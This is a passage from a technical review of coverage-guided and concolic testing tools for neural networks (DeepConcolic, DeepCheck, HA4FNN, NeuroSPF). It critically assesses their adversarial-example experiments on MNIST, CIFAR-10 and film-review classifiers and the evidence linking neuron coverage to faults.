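DeepConcolic reached higher coverage than DeepXplore in every case, although it beat DeepXplore's best mode by less than two points on CIFAR-10 under L∞. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues give no running time for DeepConcolic beyond the 12-hour limit. They did not let DeepXplore use the same amount of time, for instance by restarting it from many images. They also don't state which activation threshold they used for DeepXplore, and a threshold above zero would lower its score. The comparison therefore suggests that a slow, targeted search can activate units that a quick gradient search misses,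 but it doesn't show which tool would reach higher coverage in the same amount of time.

Reaching 97.60% coverage required at most one added test per hidden unit, because each test that DeepConcolic adds for neuron coverage activates at least one unit that no earlier test did. The network with 152 hidden units mentioned earlier would need at most 152 tests for full coverage, but it has up to 2^152 activation patterns.

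### How many tests were adversarial

Sun and colleagues also report an "adversary %" for each criterion. They never define it, but the most natural reading is the percentage of generated tests that failed the robustness oracle within the distance limits described earlier. In this table, the number in brackets is the smallest distance at which DeepConcolic found an adversarial example:

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
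|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% (0.0039) | 0.79% (0.0039) | 0.53% (1) | 5.59% (1) |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% (0.1215) | 0.36% (0.0039) | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% (0.0806) | 7.71% (0.0113) | 0.09% (1) | 4.13% (1) |

The smallest distances in this table show most convincingly that DeepConcolic found real faults. A pixel in these images has 256 possible levels, so the smallest possible L∞ distance between two different images is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The smallest possible L0 distance is 1. Hardly anyone would argue that the correct label changes at these distances.

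The percentages are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues used a different setup for the other two criteria. They started from 1,000 images instead of one and tested only a subset of the units, without saying how many units they tested or how they chose them. The gap between 13.93% for neuron coverage and 0.02% for sign-sign coverage (about one test in 5,000) therefore reflects more than the choice of criterion. Still, sign-sign coverage is much more demanding than neuron coverage, and nothing in these results suggests that its extra requirements helped find adversarial examples.

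Comparing the two distances for neuron coverage is safer, because the criterion and the number of seeds stay the same. On MNIST, coverage was almost equal, at 97.60% under L∞ and 95.91% under L0, yet the adversarial rate was 26 times higher under L∞. Two test suites with nearly the same coverage can therefore differ greatly in how many faults they expose. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial rate was higher under L0. Sun and colleagues noticed this variation and recommend examining coverage criteria under several distances.

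Sun and colleagues also do not report how often random changes of the same size would alter the label, so their experiments do not show whether targeting inactive units finds faults faster than making random changes. They compare DeepConcolic with DeepXplore only on coverage, apart from a few sample images.

Coverage itself also varied by criterion. Sun and colleagues call it high overall but limited for neuron boundary coverage.

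### The Lipschitz test

The Lipschitz constant experiment did have a baseline. Sun and colleagues took 50 images from each dataset and treated the surroundings of each image as a separate region. For each region, they tested constants from 0.01 to 20 in steps of 0.01, looking for pairs of inputs whose ratio of output distance to input distance exceeded the constant. The baseline drew up to a million random pairs from the same region.

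For one MNIST image, the largest ratio among the random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic's compass search reached 10.38, and most of its ratios were between 3.5 and 10. It also clearly outperformed random sampling across the 50 images of each collection.

A pair with a ratio of 10.38 proves that no constant below 10.38 is valid in that region, and anyone can check this by running the network on the two inputs. Someone who relied on the random pairs would have thought the network about three times less sensitive than it is. The search gives no upper limit, so the true constant could be higher.

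Random sampling is also a weak baseline. Sun and colleagues point out that most pairs of images in a high-dimensional region have small ratios, so a method that moves towards larger ones has a big advantage. The result supports optimisation over random sampling, but it is not evidence for symbolic analysis, because compass search builds no path condition.

### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

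The original argument for neuron coverage compared it with code coverage. Pei and colleagues, in *DeepXplore* (2017), measured both on ten random test inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of thoroughness. Code coverage is a poor standard for comparison because a network's code runs nearly the same lines on any input. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images reached neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks, so neuron coverage does vary, but that does not show that it is related to faults.

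DeepGauge, another early study, added adversarial examples to a test suite and found that most of its coverage measures went up. DeepConcolic relies on the reverse effect, that raising coverage leads to adversarial examples, which this result does not show.

Li and colleagues questioned that step in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs were very sparse. They concluded that high-coverage testing had probably found faults because its searches were aimed at adversarial examples, rather than because of the coverage. This explanation doesn't apply directly to DeepConcolic, whose linear program has no condition on the label. But the spread of adversarial examples makes the missing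 baseline more important, because almost any search will find some if they are everywhere.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger test. They took two standard gradient attacks, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and modified them to raise neuron coverage as well. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the modified search minimises a sum of three terms:

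a · (loss that falls as the network is misled) + (size of the change) + b · (unevenness of the activations in each layer)

The constants a and b set the balance between the terms. The third term is new, and reducing it pulls the units in a layer towards their average activation, which switches on units that would otherwise stay inactive. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied b, the layers involved and other settings to produce test suites with different levels of coverage.

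They generated 2,095 suites with more than 200,000 images in total. The eight networks included four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that predict a car's steering angle, and ranged from 478 to 563,210 neurons. For each suite they measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared it with three qualities that a test suite should have:

- defect detection, measured by how often the attack succeeded
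- naturalness, measured by two standard scores for how realistic images look
- output impartiality, measured by how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible labels

Each quality yielded 64 results, which came out as follows:

| Quality | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
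| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Their explanation for the impartiality result is that some labels come with higher neuron coverage by default, so a search for coverage tends to find inputs that the network gives those labels.

These numbers are strong evidence against adding neuron coverage to an attack's objective. They are weaker evidence about coverage in general, because any second goal restricts the search for the first and can be expected to lower the attack's success rate somewhat. DeepConcolic avoids this trade-off because it looks for the nearest input that activates a unit and checks the label afterwards. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the objective of test generation. They also note that researchers have found a similar lack of correlation between code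 coverage and defects in ordinary software.

Studies with other designs have mostly reached similar conclusions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-based testing methods, along with the empirical studies of whether they work. It reports that *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that adding inputs that raise coverage doesn't necessarily make a network more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) extended that work to more data sets and networks, and again found that quality did not improve with coverage.

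The size of a test suite can distort such comparisons, because adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of faults found. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) therefore compares suites of equal size that contain different shares of adversarial examples. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, coverage measured by criteria based on single neurons' outputs did not rise with the share of adversarial examples. Neuron coverage did rise with the number of classes in a suite, especially when that number was small. It may therefore help detect a suite that omits whole classes, although a tester with labelled data could just count the classes.

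Harel-Canada and colleagues mention, however, that DeepTest, an earlier study of self-driving networks, found preliminary signs that neuron coverage correlates with defect detection. Zhou and colleagues (2025) altered inputs in ways that should not affect the output and counted how often the output changed anyway. According to Guo and colleagues, some coverage measures correlated with this rate, but the correlations did not hold across data sets, types of alteration and test suite sizes.

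Two further studies in the survey make fault counts, including DeepConcolic's, harder to interpret. Riccio and Tonella (2023) found that test generators often produce inputs whose correct label differs from the original's, so the network's changed prediction may be correct. Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that generators tend to produce many redundant failures from a few kinds of change. A rate of 13.93% could therefore reflect many separate weaknesses or a single weakness found repeatedly.

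### Finer criteria

One reply to these findings is that neuron coverage is simply too coarse. It records whether a unit was ever active, and ignores how strongly and in what combination with other units. Researchers have proposed dozens of finer criteria, of which these are typical:

- k-multisection neuron coverage divides the range of values that each unit took in training into k sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach.
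- Surprise coverage measures how far a test's activations are from those of the training data, divides the possible distances into bands, and counts how many bands the tests reach.
- Importance-driven coverage, from Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, picks out the units that matter most to the network's decisions, groups their typical outputs into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach.

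Some of these criteria do better. Gerasimou and colleagues report that their criterion was useful on several systems and data sets. In the equal-size comparison above, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which one form of surprise coverage picked out ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong better than both neuron-based coverage and measures of the network's uncertainty did. But surprise coverage poorly reflected the number of classes in a suite, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the earlier criteria are not reliably sensitive to both errors and diversity.

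In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which replaces the yes-or-no record of each unit with a measure of how unit outputs vary over the test suite. For a single unit, NLC is the variance of its output. For a layer, it is the average absolute covariance over all pairs of units, which captures how the units vary together. For a network, it is the sum over the layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed the existing criteria.

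Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did.

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when a new test increases it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two tests have no effect. If 5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot tell what share of the testing is done.

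They also dispute the evidence that NLC works better. Yuan and colleagues judged criteria by whether they gave higher scores to suites assumed to be more diverse, but diversity is not the same as coverage. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped to develop surprise coverage, a rival criterion, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

DeepConcolic has a more basic problem with NLC. The tool needs a list of separate requirements that it can meet one at a time, and NLC provides no such list. The tool's formulas also cannot multiply two unknowns, so they cannot express the squares in a variance. k-multisection coverage would fit much better, because "this unit's value lies in this section" is a pair of linear inequalities.

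Measuring coverage is easier than generating tests that achieve it. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), a group that includes developers of both DeepConcolic and DeepCheck, released DNNCov with their paper *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. The tool reports six kinds of coverage for an existing test suite, including neuron coverage, neuron boundary coverage and the criteria based on MC/DC.

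### From single units to hidden features

Some of DeepConcolic's developers took a different route. In 2021 Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, including Xiaowei Huang from the original team, published *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features*. Their starting point is that what a layer has learned usually lies in patterns across many units, so a test should aim at those patterns. The method has four steps:

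1. Run the network on a data set and record the outputs of the chosen hidden layers.
2. Reduce each layer's outputs to a few numbers that capture most of their variation. Principal component analysis, for example, does this with weighted sums of the outputs. These numbers are the hidden features.
3. Divide the range of each feature into intervals.
4. Build a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with a table of probabilities for each one. Here every feature is a variable, and its table gives the probability of each of its intervals, depending on the intervals of the features in the layer before.

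Coverage then concerns the features' intervals and the dependencies between features in successive layers. The linear program from the previous section can still generate tests, because a weighted sum of unit outputs is linear once the activation pattern is fixed.

The example network shows what this can add. Neuron coverage could not tell the input (0.9, 0.3) from (0.9, 0.4), although only the second exposed a fault. Suppose that the analysis had produced the feature

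f = ReLU(u1) − ReLU(u2)

While both units are active, f equals (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1), or 1 − 2·x2, so f is 0.4 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. If one interval ends at 0.25, the two inputs fall on different sides, and a tool starting from (0.9, 0.3) would look for an input with f at most 0.25, which requires x2 to be at least 0.375. One of the nearest solutions is (0.9, 0.375), with scores of 0.525 for A and 0.6 for B, so the search finds an adversarial example at distance 0.075.

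However, this success depends on where the interval ends. With a boundary at 0.35, the tool could stop at (0.9, 0.325), where A scores 0.575 and B scores 0.5, so the label stays A. Finer intervals would help, but they multiply the number of requirements.

Berthier and colleagues implemented the method in DeepConcolic and adapted its search to generate tests that exercise hidden features better. The Bayesian network gives the probability of a combination of features, so after testing it can also flag rare inputs to a running system or detect when incoming data no longer resemble the data used to estimate those probabilities. As with coverage of units, though, the question is whether better coverage of features finds more faults. An experiment could test this by comparing suites of equal size, some chosen for feature coverage and some at random, and counting the distinct faults each one finds.

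### The 2025 survey on concolic methods

In their section on concolic testing, Guo and colleagues discuss only two papers, both by Sun and colleagues. They credit this work with bringing the technique to neural networks, but find that a "relatively shallow representation" of what a network does limits the technique's effectiveness. Current methods work at the level of neuron activations, and Guo and colleagues recommend abstractions that capture broader structure or meaning. They don't discuss the Bayesian-network extension, which attempts to provide such abstractions.

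According to the survey, the problem is that networks lack explicit control flow, which makes any symbolic encoding ambiguous. This is not quite right for ReLU networks, because their encoding is exact. The difficulty is knowing which paths matter. The evidence better supports the survey's broader conclusion that structural coverage correlates only weakly with robustness and fairness, and that increasing it does not necessarily find more errors. However, most of that evidence comes from small image classifiers. Of the 89 papers in the survey, 64 used MNIST and 48 used CIFAR-10.

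## How DeepCheck ranks input features and finds adversarial examples

DeepCheck searches directly for inputs that the network mislabels, rather than for new coverage. It takes one seed input, holds the seed's activation pattern fixed, lets one or two features vary, and uses a solver to find values that change the label. It can therefore find faults that a search for new neuron coverage misses, such as those near (0.9, 0.3) in the example network.

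An image has hundreds of features, so DeepCheck also has to choose which ones to vary. It ranks them using the same coefficients that it uses to search for adversarial examples.

### Computing the coefficients

On a fixed pattern, each output score is a linear function of the inputs:

score = C1·x1 + C2·x2 + … + Cn·xn + B

The coefficient Ci is the amount by which the score rises when feature i rises by 1. A general-purpose concolic tool could derive these formulas, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that building the path condition for even one path can take considerable time. The condition can also be hard for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas over numbers has a solution. The formulas are long, although the inequalities they express are simple.

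DeepCheck avoids the long formulas by working with numbers. It runs the translated network on the seed and keeps a list of coefficients for every unit, with one entry per input feature:

1. Each input feature starts with a 1 for itself and a 0 for every other feature.
2. Each unit's list is the weighted sum of the lists in the previous layer, using the same weights that the unit applies to their values.
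3. If the unit turns out to be inactive, all the entries in its list become 0.

For the example network and the seed (0.9, 0.3), u1 gets the list (1, −1) and u2 gets (1, 1). Both units are active, so they keep their lists. Score A has the coefficients (1, −1) and score B has (2, 2), which match the earlier formulas x1 − x2 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.95. For the seed (0.6, 0.1), where u2 is inactive, score B would have the coefficients (0, 0).

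Because the function is linear, each coefficient is also the partial derivative of the score with respect to its feature, which ordinary neural network software computes by backpropagation. Gopinath and colleagues point out this equivalence and add that any gradient-based method could do the ranking. They use the coefficients because the attack produces them anyway. The ranking therefore doesn't show that symbolic execution can do something that gradients cannot.

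### Three importance scores

DeepCheck ranks features by their coefficients in the score of the predicted label. It offers three versions:

- *abs* is the absolute value of the coefficient. It measures how strongly a change in the feature moves the score, in either direction.
- *co* is the coefficient with its sign. Features that raise the score most come first, and those that lower it most come last.
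- *coi* is the coefficient times the feature's current value. It measures how much the feature contributes to the score of this particular input.

The versions can produce very different rankings. Gopinath and colleagues list the top pixels under each version for an image of a 3. Pixel 742 ranks first under both *abs* and *co*, with a coefficient of about 1.14. Pixels are numbered row by row from 0 to 783, so pixel 742 is in the second-to-last row, which handwritten digits rarely reach. It is not among the top pixels listed under *coi*, where pixel 434 ranks first with a coefficient of 0.914 and a score of 1.365.

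Gopinath and colleagues also offer the rankings as explanations of the network's decisions, partly because the highest-ranked pixels trace the shape of the digit. They trace it most clearly under *coi*, but this is weak evidence. A black pixel has the value 0, so *coi* scores it 0 whatever its coefficient, and even poor coefficients would tend to pick out the digit.

### Searching for another label

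Once it has chosen the symbolic features, DeepCheck fixes all the others at their seed values and gives the solver three groups of conditions:

- the path condition, with one inequality for each hidden unit whose sum depends on a symbolic feature
- the requirement that a particular wrong label outscore every other label
- the lower and upper limits of each symbolic feature

For the seed (0.9, 0.3) of the example network, with x2 symbolic, the solutions were the values between 0.35 and 0.9. A solver might return 0.4 or just as well 0.89, because the query does not minimise the size of the change. The attack limits the L0 distance but not how far each feature moves.

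With a single symbolic feature, every condition is a lower or upper bound on one number, so a tool could find the answer by comparing the bounds, without a solver. Solvers become useful with two or more symbolic features, when the conditions describe a region rather than an interval.

### What an unsolvable query proves

Gopinath and colleagues claim that the network is proven robust to changes in the chosen number of features if the solver finds no solution. *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks*, a two-page version of the work by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues, similarly offers a guarantee that the network "is behaving as expected". Both claims are too strong, as the other feature of the example network shows.

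With only x1 symbolic, the query had no solution on the seed's pattern, which requires x1 to exceed 0.7. Lower values of x1 can still change the label on other patterns. For example, setting x1 to 0.32 gives u1 = 0.02 and u2 = −0.38, so A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.05. The solver missed this input because u2 is inactive, which puts the input outside the seed's pattern.

The failed query therefore proves only that no x1 above 0.7 changes the label. All the values that do change it are below 0.35. In general, an unsolvable query proves only that the label can't be changed by setting the chosen features to values that preserve the seed's pattern.

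For a single feature, the gap is easy to close in principle by running one query for each pattern. As x1 falls from 1 to 0, the example network passes through three patterns, with boundaries at 0.7 and 0.3. Three queries would cover the whole range, and the second would find x1 = 0.32. With more symbolic features, the number of patterns to check can grow quickly.

The same seed shows that the most important feature need not be the easiest to attack. The scores are:

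| Feature | *abs* | *co* | *coi* | Can change the label on this pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | no |
| x2 | 1 | −1 | −0.3 | yes |

x1 comes first under *co* and *coi* and ties under *abs*, yet only x2 works. One reason is that the ranking considers only the score of the predicted label. Raising x2 lowers score A and also raises score B, so the gap closes three times as fast as it does when x1 rises. The other reason is that the ranking ignores how far a feature can move. x1 is already at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1.

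*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (2024), which extends PyCT, instead ranks features by their SHAP scores, estimates of how much each feature contributes to an output.

### One-pixel attacks on ten digits

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepCheck on an MNIST network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten ReLU units each, and ten outputs. They chose a simple network to keep the analysis manageable. The network's accuracy was 92%, which is low for MNIST. They used ten training images, one of each digit.

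For each image they made every pixel symbolic in turn, and called a pixel attackable if some value changed the label without changing the pattern. They then counted how many pixels DeepCheck had to try before the first success, either scanning from the top left or following one of the rankings:

| Digit | New label | Attackable pixels | Of these, in the top 10% by *coi* | Tries, scanning | Tries, *abs* | Tries, *co* | Tries, *coi* |
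|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 17 | 244 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 489 | 60 | 23 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 516 | 119 | 66 | 19 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 346 | 254 | 169 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 71 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 103 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 or 8 | 1 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | 47 | 22 | 156 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 211 | 142 | 86 | 19 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 240 | 169 | 98 | 13 |
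| Total | | 126 | 72 | 2,862 | 766 | 453 | 84 |

Every image had at least one attackable pixel. The resulting misclassifications are convincing faults, because turning one pixel black does not change a 3 into an 8. Of the 126 attackable pixels, 108 were in the images of 0, 5 and 7.

The *coi* ranking never needed more than 21 tries, and its first choice worked for four images. The scan is a poor baseline because it begins in the empty margin at the top of the image. A random order would be fairer. If *a* of the 784 pixels are attackable, a random order needs 785/(*a* + 1) tries on average, or about 1,970 in total over the ten images. The *coi* ranking needed 84, which is still far fewer. Part of that advantage must come from skipping black pixels, and Gopinath and colleagues concede that the success of *coi* on MNIST is "a little obvious" for this reason. Ranking pixels by brightness alone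 would have shown how much the coefficients add.

The *coi* ranking is better at finding a first attack than at finding all of them. In their discussion, Gopinath and colleagues write that the top 10% of pixels is enough to generate all possible one-pixel attacks. Their own table contradicts this. The top 10% by *coi* contains 72 of the 126 attackable pixels, or 57%, and it contains all of them for only five of the ten images. (The percentages in the 2018 preprint imply 73, apparently because the later table rounds down.)

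Extending the list from 78 pixels to 235 finds only one more attackable pixel. The missing pixels are probably black ones that change the label when brightened, since *coi* ranks all such pixels near the bottom. The image of a 4 fits this explanation, as the top 30% by *abs* contains all six of its attackable pixels, while the top 30% by *coi* contains only four.

### Two-pixel attacks

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, too many to test them all with DeepCheck. Gopinath and colleagues therefore took the top 39 pixels by *coi* in each of ten images and tested all 741 pairs among them. Of the 7,410 pairs tested, 2,830 changed the label.

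Most of these successful pairs add nothing new because they include a pixel that can change the label alone. Any pair with such a pixel succeeds, since the other pixel can keep its value. The image of a 3 had 93 successful pairs, including all 38 that contain its one attackable pixel. Over all ten images, 819 successful pairs, or 11% of the pairs tested, contained no pixel that worked alone. The 2019 paper reports this figure as 819 attackable pixels, but the figure counts pairs.

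The same caution applies to how quickly the search succeeds. For seven images, the two top-ranked pixels already formed a successful pair, but in five of those cases one of the two pixels worked alone, and only the images of 1 and 9 needed both. A second symbolic pixel also made a difference for the images of 3 and 8. For the 3, a successful pair appeared among the top three pixels, while the first single pixel to work ranked 21st. For the 8, a successful pair appeared among the top four, while the first single pixel to work ranked 19th.

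These results show that a small network can have many faults within a single activation pattern, but ten images are too few to show how common such faults are. An unsuccessful search for pairs would have proved little, since the 741 pairs are about 0.2% of all possible pairs and the search covers only one pattern.

### A comparison with the fast gradient sign method

Gopinath and colleagues used one image, the 3, to compare DeepCheck with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The method computes the gradient of the training loss for the seed, then moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases that loss.

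On this image, the gradient attack had to change almost every pixel in the digit, while DeepCheck changed one. DeepCheck's adversarial example also had a very different activation pattern from the seed.

This difference arises because the gradient attack keeps the L∞ distance small without limiting the L0 distance, while DeepCheck does the reverse. In the example network, raising either feature favors B over A, so the gradient attack raises both. From (0.9, 0.3), a step of 0.04 reaches the earlier adversarial example (0.94, 0.34). DeepCheck changes only x2, but has to raise it by more than 0.05. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the L∞ distances for the image of the 3, so their comparison does not show which attack makes the less noticeable change.

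The DeepCheck paper suggests that adversarial examples with the same activation pattern as the seed input could help to debug or repair a network, for instance by training it further on inputs that share that pattern. The paper does not test this.

### Changing words in film reviews

The 2019 paper also applies DeepCheck to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network has a convolutional layer of ReLU units and a single output, and it classified 76% of reviews correctly. Its input is 30 words, each represented by an embedding, a list of 30 numbers chosen so that words from similar contexts have similar lists.

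Changing one number in an embedding would not correspond to changing a word. The attack therefore works on whole words:

1. Add up the importance scores of the 30 numbers in each word's embedding, and rank the words by the total.
2. Make all the numbers of the top few words symbolic, and solve for a different label on the same activation pattern.
3. Replace each resulting list of numbers with the nearest embedding of a real word.
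4. Run the network on the new text to see whether the label has really changed.

Gopinath and colleagues switched from the SMT solver Z3 to a linear programming solver because there were so many unknowns. Each solution must be checked after it is mapped to the nearest real word, because that word can be some distance from the solution and can give the text a different activation pattern. Some solutions failed this check. An unsolvable query would also be little evidence about real text, since the query covers only embeddings that keep the same pattern.

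Gopinath and colleagues compared this ranking with a random choice of words on 11 texts. The ranking needed fewer changes in seven texts and more in four, a split that would not be surprising by chance. The averages favour the ranking more clearly, with 6.7 words changed per text against 14.4 for the random choice.

However, the network had already misclassified three of the 11 texts. With only two classes, changing the network's prediction for such a text makes it match the text's original label, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The ranking needed fewer changes for six of the eight texts that the network classified correctly.

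It is also unclear how many of the new texts should keep their original label. In one negative review, the attack replaced "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode". The text is still negative, but the network classified it as positive. In another, the attack changed "good film" to "breakdown confronts", which is close to nonsense. The largest attack using the ranking replaced 17 of the 30 words. Gopinath and colleagues judged a few examples themselves but report no ratings by other readers.

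### Dropping the activation pattern

HA4FNN, a later method, drops DeepCheck's central requirement that the new input keep the seed's pattern, and it replaces the SMT solver with a short heuristic. Nguyễn's doctoral thesis in Vietnamese, *Các phương pháp đảm bảo tính chắc chắn* (2023), describes the method, which appeared in the journal *Automated Software Engineering* in 2022.

HA4FNN begins much like DeepCheck. It translates the network into C, runs the program on the seed, and expresses each score as a linear function of the pixels. All the pixels are symbolic at this stage. For each wrong label i, it then sets up one inequality:

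score of the correct label − score of label i − k < 0

The setting k is zero or negative. At 0, label i only has to win. At −50, it has to win by more than 50 points. The heuristic solves the inequality as follows:

1. Look at each pixel's coefficient on the left-hand side. If it is negative, plan to raise the pixel to 255, the maximum. Otherwise plan to lower it to 0.
2. Compute how much this change would reduce the left-hand side, which is the size of the coefficient times the distance the pixel would move.
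3. Sort the pixels by this reduction, largest first.
4. Change the pixels in that order until the left-hand side is negative.

This procedure always takes the largest remaining reduction, so it would change the fewest possible pixels if the linear formula were accurate everywhere. But the formula is guaranteed only for inputs with the seed's activation pattern, and setting a pixel to an extreme value can easily change that pattern. HA4FNN therefore runs the network on the resulting candidate to check its label.

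On the example network, the features run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. At the input (0.9, 0.3), the score of A minus the score of B is −x1 − 3·x2 + 1.95, which equals 0.15. Both coefficients are negative, so raising either feature reduces this difference. Raising x1 to 1 would reduce it by 0.1, and raising x2 to 1 would reduce it by 2.1. With k = 0, HA4FNN therefore changes only x2 and returns (0.9, 1). The network gives this input scores of 0 for A and 1.85 for B, so the attack succeeds. With k = −2, HA4FNN would have to change both features.

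This ranking avoids both problems that put x1 ahead of x2 in DeepCheck, because it uses the difference between two scores and accounts for how far each feature can move. Its drawback is that HA4FNN makes a larger change than necessary, moving x2 by 0.7 when 0.06 would have been enough.

### How HA4FNN compares with DeepCheck

Nguyễn tested HA4FNN on 12 networks with between 16 and 240 hidden units. Four of the networks classified MNIST digits, four classified clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and four classified handwritten letters. For each network, the seeds were the images it classified correctly among the first 500 training images.

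DeepCheck's code was not available, so Nguyễn wrote a new version and ran it with two SMT solvers, Z3 and SMTInterpol. In each run, it made the 1, 20 or 40 top-ranked pixels symbolic. The table gives the share of seeds for which each method found an adversarial example, averaged over the networks:

| Method | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HA4FNN | k = 0 | 92.7% |
| HA4FNN | k = −10 | 95.3% |
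| HA4FNN | k = −50 | 98.7% |
| DeepCheck with Z3 | 1 / 20 / 40 pixels | 0.7% / 14.2% / 16.9% |
| DeepCheck with SMTInterpol | 1 / 20 / 40 pixels | 0.7% / 11.8% / 26.8% |

HA4FNN typically changed between one and about 20 pixels. When Nguyễn counted only one-pixel attacks, HA4FNN's success rate was 54.3%, compared with 0.7% for DeepCheck. One-pixel attacks succeeded less often on larger networks. On the MNIST network with 240 hidden units, HA4FNN's succeeded on one of 500 images.

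The one-pixel comparison is unfair to DeepCheck. Nguyễn ran it on only the top-ranked pixel, whereas the original tool moves on to the next pixel after a failure. In the original study, DeepCheck would have failed on six of the ten images if it had stopped after one pixel. HA4FNN chooses a pixel separately for each wrong label, so it gets up to nine attempts per digit and 25 per letter.

The new version also performed much worse than the original. One of the MNIST networks had the same layers as the network in the DeepCheck papers. The top-ranked pixel worked for four of ten images in the original study but for none of 482 with the new version. The weights and images differed, but the gap is very large. Nguyễn checked that the translated program computed the same values as the network, but this check would not reveal a problem in the ranking.

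Nguyễn blames the low success rate partly on the SMT solvers. With one symbolic pixel, this cannot be right as long as the solver finishes, because the conditions are bounds on a single number. If the solver reports no solution, a better solver would not find one either. Both solvers had the same success rate, and SMTInterpol took about a second or less on every network. The choice of pixel is a likelier explanation. Even counting only attacks that keep the seed's pattern, DeepCheck succeeded on more images than HA4FNN for three of the four clothing networks.

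The solvers clearly did limit DeepCheck's success with 20 or 40 symbolic pixels. Any solution with 20 symbolic pixels is also a solution with 40, so the success rate should never fall as the number rises. Yet on one clothing network, Z3's success rate dropped from 25.5% to 3.7%. Some of its queries ran for more than 40 minutes, so it presumably ran out of time. DeepCheck's rates in these rows are therefore lower limits on what a search within one pattern could find. A linear programming solver, like the one Gopinath and colleagues used for the film reviews, would probably have done better.

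HA4FNN's reported average of 0.40 seconds covers only the heuristic and excludes symbolic execution, which took about 1.5 seconds more on the largest MNIST network. With one symbolic pixel, Z3 was faster than the heuristic on seven of the 12 networks. HA4FNN's advantage is that its time hardly depends on how many pixels change.

For each network, HA4FNN found one-pixel attacks on a different activation pattern for 243 images on average, and on the seed's own pattern for only 33. Many one-pixel faults therefore lie outside the pattern DeepCheck searches, which is a serious problem for the claim that an unsolvable query proves robustness. The ratio is probably exaggerated, because HA4FNN always moves pixels to an extreme value. In the example network, it sets x2 to 1, which produces a different pattern, and skips all the successful values between 0.35 and 0.9 that keep the original one.

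HA4FNN has no path condition, so little of symbolic execution remains in it. Nguyễn contrasts the method with derivative-based attacks, but its coefficients are the derivatives of the score difference at the seed, and backpropagation would compute them without any C program. Nguyễn's experiments compare HA4FNN only with DeepCheck, although the natural baseline would be a gradient attack that also changes only a few pixels, such as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses derivatives to choose them.

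## How general symbolic execution engines run networks

DeepConcolic and DeepCheck build their constraints with code written specifically for neural networks. NeuroSPF and PyCT instead translate the network into an ordinary program and run it in a general symbolic execution engine. The engine already handles path conditions, constraint solving and search, so the developers mainly have to supply the translation. However, these engines run a network far more slowly than neural network software does.

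### NeuroSPF and the translation to Java

*NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates networks trained in Keras, a widely used neural network library, into Java. It then runs them in Symbolic PathFinder (SPF), an established engine for Java programs that supports both symbolic and concolic execution. It translates a ReLU layer into a loop with one if-statement per unit, much as DeepCheck does. It also handles convolutional, pooling and softmax layers.

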